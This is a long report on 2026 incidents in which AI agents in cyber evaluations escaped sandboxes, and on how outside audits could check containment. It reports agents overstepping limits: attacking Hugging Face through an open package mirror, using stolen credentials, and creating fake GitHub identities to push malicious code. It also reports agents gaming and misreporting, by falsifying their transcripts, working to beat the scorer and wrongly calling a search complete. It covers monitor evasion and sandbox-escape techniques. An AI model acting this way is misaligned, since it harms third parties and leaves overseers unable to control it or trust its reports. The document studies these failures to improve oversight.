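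An audit of the developer could still have exposed the weakness without anyone visiting Irregular, if the auditor had asked how Anthropic knew that its evaluators' sandboxes were sealed. Anthropic now says it had no process for verifying this and had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so the auditor would have found that it had no evidence. OpenAI, Meta and Google would presumably have had trouble with the same question, since all three used the same evaluator and none caught the problem.

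### Months without anyone noticing

The January incident went undetected for about seven months and the earliest of Anthropic's other three for about three. Google's lasted roughly two months.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on July 21 prompted Anthropic's review, and on July 27 Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular told OpenAI two days later and had told all the affected developers by the end of July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Without OpenAI's disclosure, the tests might well have continued with the connection open.

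Preparing for outside review led Anthropic to find the fourth incident, the January break-in. While gathering records to share with METR in August, the company discovered that the search for its July review had missed many records, including those of the break-in. An AI agent had done that search. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic blamed haste and admitted relying on Claude's statement that the search was complete. The company then widened the review to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

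Having to hand the evidence to METR exposed a gap in Anthropic's published review before METR had investigated anything. This is only one case, and a company preparing for a hostile inspector might include fewer records, but it suggests that an audit can be useful before the auditor starts work. Anthropic says it has since signed an eight-week agreement that gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

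### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker can download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 21 percent rate is a weak guide to how Mythos 5 would behave elsewhere.

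In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found them. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of a technical barrier.

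A connection test would have been useless here because the agents were meant to have internet access. The weaknesses were in the agents' permissions and monitoring. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it didn't explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation live. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour after general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of July 28. Detection within three days compares well with seven months, but it depended on one agent producing traffic strange enough to trigger an alarm.

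Some of the prompts were also wrong. In a number of runs, a misconfiguration led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the permitted scope. This resembles the impossible tasks that preceded agents' misconduct at OpenAI. Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. This is easier to say in hindsight, but UK AISI partly agrees. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An auditor could have found this in a paperwork review by asking who had approved the internet access, when, and for which models. The audit would have had to happen before July 25, which seems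 feasible because UK AISI describes open internet access as standard in its cyber tests. However, UK AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so an auditor who sampled only a few of those might have been reassured.

It's harder to say what UK AISI should have done with such a finding. Limiting agents to a list of approved download sites would not have been enough, because programmers get many of their tools from GitHub, where the worst behaviour took place. The control would have had to let agents download from GitHub but stop them from opening accounts or posting there. UK AISI is now building more precise network limits and live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions. It will also require a specific justification for internet access and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

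No company audit would have covered any of this. UK AISI is a government body, and a law that requires developers to hire auditors doesn't obviously apply to it.

### Who audits the evaluator

These cases could suggest that outside testing makes things worse. Each evaluator adds another network on which a hacking agent runs with reduced safeguards, often under a deadline. There also seem to be few evaluators. Irregular, which has raised $80 million according to TechRepublic, worked for four of the largest developers, so poor practices at one firm put models from all four on the open internet. A developer that did all its own testing would only have to check its own firewall.

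But the record of in-house testing is no better. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran on its own network. After July, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Giving up outside testing would also mean relying on developers to measure the danger of their own products. Something like this happened for a while after the incidents, when Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models but paused its internal ones only briefly.

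Having one evaluator for four developers also had an advantage. Once Anthropic reported the fault, Irregular could search all four developers' records and warn the others within days. Four separate evaluators might have taken much longer to realise they had the same problem.

The evidence better supports the view that evaluators need the same oversight as developers. The controls that failed were ordinary ones, and Anthropic says that evaluators' infrastructure needs the same monitoring and hardening as its own. Deciding who should provide this oversight is difficult.

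For now, the standards for outside evaluators come mostly from developers. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default the sandbox should have no internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before each evaluation begins. The evaluator should also confirm that the task is solvable, state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description of the environment, and monitor the run live. These practices address nearly everything that went wrong at both Irregular and UK AISI. But Irregular could have made the same commitment in good faith in the spring, because it believed its environments were isolated, so someone still has to test the connection.

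Having developers supervise the organisations that judge them also creates a conflict of interest. A developer could use a security requirement to delay or end an unwelcome test. Irregular calls the developers its customers. Perhaps out of courtesy, it timed its report to follow their public statements, so it did not speak publicly about the break-ins until they had.

Politicians have also put their questions to developers. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about the company's containment, its monitoring and its process for approving reduced safeguards, even though the letter attributes the open connection to Irregular. Questioning Meta is reasonable because it chose its evaluator and could have asked for proof of isolation. But that reasoning doesn't extend to UK AISI, since a developer can hardly be responsible for how a government institute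 sets up its network.

Licensing evaluators would be one way to have someone else check them. In the meantime, UK AISI has asked METR, another evaluator, for an independent review, and they are still working out its scope. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the firewall rules. A similar review might explain why Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer but leave UK AISI's network controls largely unexamined. METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, so checking evaluators is starting to depend on a few organisations too.

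## What outside reviewers found when AI companies let them in

METR carried out or took part in most of the outside reviews inside AI companies in 2026, including two at OpenAI that overlapped in the summer. These reviews are the most direct evidence of what an external audit might find, because the reviewers worked with the companies' real models, records and staff. But the companies had agreed to every review and had a large say in what the reviewers looked at.

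### What reviewers examined before July

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 set an encouraging precedent because OpenAI quickly fixed the problems the team found. However, the work covered a product, not OpenAI's research networks.

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow within months. According to The Decoder, the report also documented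 dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major companies.

This forecast was good in hindsight. Some of the agents at OpenAI were soon running a message board and using internet access that nobody had approved. But METR's executive summary does not mention whether anyone examined research sandboxes or their egress. The information it lists would not have been enough to find the weak package mirror, because a company can describe its monitoring accurately and still leave out a firewall rule it has misunderstood.

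A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its agents. METR's progress report (2026) says the researcher posed as a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that a real model would have found this much harder, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught the researcher's notes and brainstorming if they could have read them.

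METR's *Featured Research* dates the results of that exercise to March 26. The January break-in from Irregular's test environment had already happened by then, without Anthropic's knowledge. An outside expert with access to internal systems therefore worked at Anthropic for weeks without the break-in coming to light. The researcher's assignment was Anthropic's own monitoring, so this is no criticism of their work, but it shows how little deep access helps with a system outside the assignment.

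### What OpenAI told METR in June

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the same day agents at OpenAI gained administrator rights over the package mirror. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report.

METR was mainly measuring capability. Its usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considers neither figure robust. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

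This was a real warning about one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, and that the rest ran on the "highly persistent" experimental model, which OpenAI says it never intended for production. An evaluation of only the models headed for release would have missed nearly all of the attackers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a nonprofit-style evaluator of deceptive behaviour in AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work it recommends, but the evidence supports it on this point.

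OpenAI also told METR about some internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR doesn't list the incidents, so it is unclear whether OpenAI mentioned the message board or the unapproved internet access that its staff had seen in May.

In its August report, METR attributes its knowledge of the earlier message boards to OpenAI's Black Hat talk and to conversations with OpenAI researchers. This is consistent with METR having first heard of them after the breach, but equally consistent with METR having known in June under a confidentiality agreement and citing the talk once it was public.

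METR found what OpenAI shared reassuring. It took OpenAI's detection and reporting of these incidents as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, and it named the "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" among the good practices. That inference looks weaker now because OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the ExploitGym evaluations, and what staff saw in May didn't reach the leaders who later had to respond. But METR also warned in the same post that this type of evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, since that takes deep access to internal systems.

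### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

On July 29, OpenAI and METR agreed to an investigation of seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI requested the question of whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they went back twice in August.

By METR's count, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and roughly 1,200 of them, at most 6 percent, used the main message board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them, more than half, went on to attack Hugging Face.

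The investigators also changed the accepted explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder and other outlets had initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents believed that the scorer, the program that grades each attempt, would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer in a forbidden way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

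The finding also bears on how many of the tasks had no proper solution. OpenAI reported that none of its models had solved 22 percent of them. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If OpenAI's scorer accepted answers obtained by other means, some tasks that OpenAI lists as solved may have been impossible as set, and its 22 percent figure would understate how many had no proper solution.

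The investigation also served as a test of the review method. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a simpler and broader search. To check the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

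Without the later visits, the reviewers would have published findings based on material the company had selected, and they would have got some things wrong. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, referred to a project stage. It was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of other agents.

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and one million of them is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. The investigators had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model used in the attack.

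METR reports that the analysis agents sometimes performed badly. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one of the attackers used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if there had been any.

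The raw records weren't fully reliable either. Agents had falsified passages in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but logs are among an auditor's main sources of evidence.

The biggest limitation for judging containment was the scope. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the planned repairs and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't question the experimental model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they hadn't seen before publication. The outside confirmation therefore covers the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's account of the firewall, the shared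 credential and the fixes.

### Three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring

During that investigation, METR and Redwood were already running another exercise at OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from each organisation examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

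The review became public on October 22. The researchers had found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI's coding agents were monitored and restricted. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

They also estimated that about 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, CNA reports. The system therefore could not monitor the remaining 6 to 25 percent. Even in eligible traffic, a monitor may fail to recognise what is wrong with an agent's work. Neither news account says whether the estimate includes evaluation runs such as ExploitGym, which had gone unmonitored in July.

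This review looks the most like the audit that OpenAI needed. In three weeks, two people found weaknesses in OpenAI's system that the company had missed, and they measured a gap that it might otherwise have described only in general terms. If they had done the same work in May, they would have had a good chance of learning that the monitors skipped cyber evaluations. They would probably have missed the mirror's internet connection, because they were studying the monitors.

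OpenAI most likely agreed to the exercise before it knew about the breach, rather than in response to it. The two researchers started on July 21, eight days after the attack ended but only one day after OpenAI worked out that it was the attacker, and access to source code is hard to arrange overnight.

That makes OpenAI look better, but it also weakens the case for relying on voluntary reviews, because a willing company and capable reviewers had presumably been planning to examine the monitoring for some time and still started too late. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on and before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

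### Who controlled the published text

All four of METR's main reviews came with conditions on what it could publish.

| Review | Dates in 2026 | What a company could do to the published text | Did the reviewers check fixes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | February 16 to March 16 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project unannounced | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Published June 26 | Approve the post, and block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Not reported |
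| Hugging Face investigation | July 29 to August 16, six days on site | Redact any non-public information, though METR could say whether the cuts mattered | No |
| Monitoring pilot | July 21 to August 11 | Redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the cuts | No |

The reviewers who got the deepest access to safeguards also worked under the most restrictive terms. OpenAI has a 61-page report on its monitoring, while everyone else has only what The Straits Times calls a broad summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of weaknesses would help an attacker. It's harder to see why the reviewers could not say on their own authority that something was missing. METR and Redwood expect more transparency next time.

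The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no power to approve its public text, which METR regards as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left quietly before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out when the findings were unfavorable. METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

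METR is unusually open about how it treats the companies it depends on. It says it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

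The Hugging Face report raises the same concern. METR says that while drafting it and negotiating redactions, it was aware that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. In June, METR said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post had led to no changes in conclusions or tone, so the August report was less independent in this respect.

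METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so money is a smaller problem than it may appear. For the Hugging Face work, it accepted about $400,000 worth of model access from OpenAI and used it all on the analysis. The access wasn't income, but the six days of work would have been useless without it, and OpenAI also decided how fast the investigators could run their queries. A company could weaken the next investigation by restricting access or query speed, without refusing anything outright.

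Reviews on these terms are not independent if independence means that the company can't choose the questions, cut the text or decline to invite the reviewer again. But METR and Redwood did publish that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had organised an attack on another company, and that dozens had falsified their own records. A reviewer that was only protecting its relationship with OpenAI would have published milder findings, so these seem trustworthy. Outsiders can't judge how much the terms kept the reviewers from finding or reporting, and Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to make any of it public.

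### The employees who talk to reviewers

METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak says he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, and that the company told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

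OpenAI denies that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns. It says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

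OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings, but outsiders can't settle this. Either way, the firings could harm future reviews. Reviewers learn much of what they know from employees who volunteer that a dataset is incomplete or that somebody saw something odd in May. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong has a reason to say less. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far OpenAI has not done so, at least formally, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

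### Agreements since October

In October Anthropic announced that it would give METR staff "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which the company considers too likely to leak. This is broader than the access to staff and transcripts that METR had when it investigated Anthropic's incidents.

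OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four outside organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The summer pilot had two researchers for three weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, and that OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons but not merely because it is unfavourable.

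The publication terms are better than those of the summer. Apollo will write two public reports and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may cut confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before publishing anything it learned only from conversations with employees, and it can say so if OpenAI refuses. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

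Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such reviews may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The November terms address access and, to a degree, resources. But the published descriptions don't commit OpenAI to fixing what the evaluators find or to letting them check the fixes.

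Apollo will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can elicit that behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Those questions might well have drawn attention to the message board in May, but answering them would not require anyone to check what a package mirror can reach.

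## What an audit of containment and network access would have to check

"No internet access" is too vague for an auditor to test. It doesn't specify which machines it covers, whether a package mirror counts as internet access, or what result would prove it false. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim about an agent is auditable only if the parties fix the policy, the scope, the records and the decision rule before the check. They also have to settle who or what writes the records. A testable version might be "Nothing on a machine that runs cyber evaluations can send data to an address outside this list of six, even if it controls the package mirror." The decision rule should also allow the verdict "cannot tell" when logs are missing.

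The 2026 failures suggest nine steps for an audit. Their order matters because someone has to list the environments and then map the routes in each one before an auditor can test those routes.

| Step | Evidence wanted | Access needed | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every environment where models run with tools | Job-scheduler and billing records, compared with the company's own list | Read access to both | Every job in a random sample belongs to a listed environment |
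| 2. Map each direct and transitive route out | Live firewall and routing settings for each environment and every service it can reach | Read access to network settings | Every route ends inside the company or at an approved address |
| 3. Inspect shared services and credentials | Permission settings, account lists, results of logging in | The agents' own credentials and an administrator's view | Each credential serves one workload, expires with it and allows only what the task needs |
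| 4. Test isolation between agent and host | Sandbox type and software version for each job, results of escape tests | Permission to run code in a copy of the sandbox | High-risk jobs run in virtual machines, and control of one gives no access to its host |
| 5. Attempt harmless outbound connections | Logs from a server the auditor owns | A command line in the sandbox, on its host and on each shared service | Nothing arrives, and every attempt raises an alert |
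| 6. Check domain names and test targets | Every domain, company and package name in the tasks | Task files and prompts | The tester owns or has reserved every name |
| 7. Measure monitoring coverage | Monitored runs as a share of all runs, alarms from planted events | Scheduler records, monitor logs, permission to plant events | Monitors cover every run with tools and catch an agreed share of planted events |
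| 8. Rehearse shutdown | A timed drill | The staff on duty and a realistic workload | Every copy stops in the agreed time, and a separate count confirms it |
| 9. Trace past alerts to decisions | Tickets, messages, interviews | Security and research records | Each sampled alert has a named decision-maker, a reason and the required escalation |

Several of these criteria come from the controls OpenAI announced after its breach. OpenAI is the only source for how well those controls work, and in August it was still building some of them.

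### Environments, routes and credentials

An auditor could start with the company's own list of environments, but it will probably be incomplete. Network settings in OpenAI's research system varied by dataset and workload, so an auditor would have to list configurations as well as names. The system also had more than one mirror, and by June 17 agents were coordinating through a second one. Scheduler and billing records are a useful check because they include jobs that teams forgot to register. The auditor's list also has to include outside evaluators' networks, or it would miss a case like Irregular's.

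The map of routes should cover every service that has outside access. OpenAI's research machines could reach the mirrors and a web cache, which fetched internet pages under central rules. On July 20 OpenAI began deleting the private network links between the research machines and the cache. It also blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic across machines, because agents had created some the day before using credentials they had taken. An auditor therefore has to check which routes exist and who can create new ones. OpenAI says it is adding controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

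OpenAI's new design bars high-risk workloads from direct and transitive internet access but lets them use a cached internet service for specific workflows. Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. So machines running high-risk agents can apparently still reach a shared service with an outside connection, which was the problem with the mirror. OpenAI may have separated the two uses properly, but its report doesn't explain how, so an auditor should ask about this early.

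The auditor should log in with the credentials and test what they allow, since a label such as "reader" may be wrong. The auditor should also compare the list of administrators with the staff directory. When OpenAI's responders cleaned up the mirror on July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents were using to exchange messages. The comparison would have quickly revealed administrator accounts that didn't belong to staff. The auditor should also check when credentials expire, because on July 9 the rebuilt mirror issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in.

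### Isolation between the agent and its host

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that ordinary containers are generally not a strong enough security boundary on their own. It recommends using a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as a minimum, with a container inside to remove unneeded privileges. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites this advice and provides evidence for it.

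Researchers from the University of Oxford and UK AISI built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. They put a container inside a virtual machine and placed a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. They then told the model to escape the container and read the file. They built a known weakness into each of the 18 tasks, ranging from careless settings to kernel flaws. Each model attempted each task five times.

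GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well, although the paper gives its success rate as 49 percent in one place and 56 percent in another. Large models did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour, but none of the models in the original study solved the hardest tasks. Within about two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. The sandbox had crashed in all 14 of its failed runs.

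The newer models did better partly because the researchers let them use 40 times as many tokens. The researchers also planted the weaknesses and ran no monitoring, so the benchmark can't show how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses. It does show that a capable model will probably find a known weakness left in a sandbox. Many attempts cost around a dollar each, so an auditor could afford hundreds. But Marchand and colleagues warn that even if no attempt succeeds within a given budget, there may still be a vulnerability.

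While the researchers were developing their environment to contain escapes, models found four unintended ways to reach the file, two of which relied on default login credentials left in the virtual machine. If specialists can overlook a default password in such an environment, an auditor should expect the same from a busy research team.

As The Stack explains, an agent that takes over a microVM's kernel still has to get through the virtualisation software to reach the host. This is possible, so the auditor should also assume that the agent succeeds. OpenAI now describes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines. To test the outer layer, the auditor needs full control of a sandbox's virtual machine and must try to connect out from it. The layer passes if it blocks the traffic.

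### Connections, alarms and the people who answer them

To test connections, the auditor sets up a server on the public internet and tries to send it a short, unique message from each point in the environment. The server's log shows whether any message arrived. An error message inside the sandbox is weaker evidence that the connection was blocked, because some traffic may have left before the error appeared.

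The auditor should send these messages with a script instead of asking a model to do it. According to an advisory in SC Media, a model may refuse a request that the system would have allowed. If the model refuses, the auditor can't tell whether the firewall would have blocked the message.

To check the targets' domain names, the auditor extracts every domain name from the task files and looks up who owns it. Testers can also use names with endings such as ".test", which internet naming rules reserve so that they never lead to a real site.

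To measure monitoring coverage, the auditor needs the total number of runs from the scheduler, because the monitor has no record of runs it never received. OpenAI's goal is to monitor the reasoning of every workload in which a model has tools, so full coverage is a reasonable criterion. METR and Redwood estimate that OpenAI's coverage is below that.

To measure how often monitors miss boundary violations in the runs they examine, an auditor can stage harmless violations at random times. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean results in tests for harmful model outputs keep the risk of wrongly certifying a system with a 1 percent failure rate below 5 percent. The same arithmetic works for missed alarms. If monitors missed 1 percent of staged violations, the chance of catching 299 in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. For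 a 5 percent miss rate, 59 violations would be enough. Both results apply only to violations like the ones the auditor staged.

The July response shows why companies should practise shutting down their models. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the model family involved. They later found another version of the model still running and stopped it on July 29. A drill should end with someone outside the team that gave the shutdown order counting the workloads still running. It should also include a case where nobody answers the alarm, since OpenAI is working on a system that would stop an evaluation automatically if staff don't respond quickly.

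Last, the auditor picks past alerts at random and finds out who decided what. OpenAI's new rules provide a standard. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour could therefore pass, which is a long time for these agents. On July 11 they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC and had posted credentials on their message board by 05:04. The rules would have helped only if a monitor had flagged something well before then.

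### An environment declared "no internet"

Suppose a company declares that its cyber test environment has no internet access. The firewall lets the sandboxes connect only to a package mirror, but lets the mirror connect to any outside address. The mirror's software is up to date but has a flaw that nobody has found. Five different checks of this environment would produce quite different reports.

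| Check | What the auditor does | What the auditor would report |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Asks whether the environment has internet access | No access, confirmed by the responsible team. Pass. |
| Configuration review | Reads the firewall rules for the sandbox and the mirror | The sandbox can reach the mirror, and the mirror can reach any address. Fail. |
| Connection test from the sandbox | Tries to reach the auditor's server directly and through ordinary package requests | Nothing arrived. Pass. |
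| Connection test from the mirror | Does the same with control of the mirror | The message arrived. Fail. |
| Adversarial test | Spends two weeks trying to get from the sandbox to the internet | Either a working route, or no route found in two weeks |

The team answers the questionnaire honestly. The connection test from the sandbox would have found the open path in Irregular's environments, but in this case it gives false reassurance, much as OpenAI's three failed attempts on July 6 did.

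The configuration review succeeds only if the reviewer also examines systems beyond the sandbox. A reviewer who checks only the sandbox's own rules will see one permitted destination, on an internal network, and may well approve it.

The adversarial test is the most expensive and the hardest to interpret, because the company may take a failed attack as proof that the mirror is safe. A successful attack does make the company more likely to act, since nobody can then dismiss the problem as theoretical. But an auditor trying to find the weakness would do better to spend a day checking the firewall rules and running a connection test from the mirror.

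Restricting the mirror to public package registries would narrow the route but might not close it. Anyone can publish on a registry, and Claude did so on PyPI. The auditor would therefore have to check whether the mirror can upload as well as download. Disconnecting the mirror during tests would leave the auditor much less to check.

### How much access the auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues describe their four assurance levels in terms of time, access and method. At the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one AI system, working mostly through the interface customers use, with some internal documents and interviews. They say such an audit can find glaring gaps between policies and documentation but not gaps between documentation and practice. In the example, the auditor would learn little more than the questionnaire had shown.

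An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditor interviews staff across several functions and sees samples of training and testing logs, along with records of past incidents and governance decisions. This should be enough to trace old alerts and find basic failures of security controls, but only in the areas the auditor samples, so an auditor whose sample leaves out the research network will miss the mirror.

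At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. Even then, Brundage and colleagues list unknown problems in open-source code among the remaining uncertainties, so an AAL-3 audit could miss the flaw in the mirror's software. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, several independent teams and tamper-evident records across the infrastructure, mainly to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels.

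The nine steps don't fit neatly into one level. Running commands on a mirror requires the kind of authority that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3, but only over a small part of the company and for a short time. An audit this narrow looks feasible now, even if AAL-3 for a whole company doesn't. The three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring was similarly narrow and short. Because such an audit would leave most of the company unexamined, the auditors should not claim that it meets AAL-3.

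Companies would have to give auditors more access than they usually do. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access independent reviewers can get. The gap is wide for containment, given that METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach without direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

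### A record of every run

An auditor who finds an open route in October will want to know which runs since January could have used it. The auditor can't determine that from the current settings alone, because someone may have changed them since January.

A commentary in SC Media proposes that every evaluation should leave a dated record. It would include the test software version, the network policy in effect, the targets, the model and its safeguard settings, whether several customers shared the environment, and an identifier for the stored evidence. The network policy in effect is the most important entry for containment, because a contract that promises isolation shows only what the parties intended.

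The commentary also suggests that customers should have a right to be told about a defect in any shared environment their tests used, even if the evaluator found it while working for someone else. Irregular warned its other customers within days, but a contract could make this a duty. The evaluator would need good records to fulfil it. Anthropic's first search for affected runs missed the January break-in, which suggests how difficult this would be without them.

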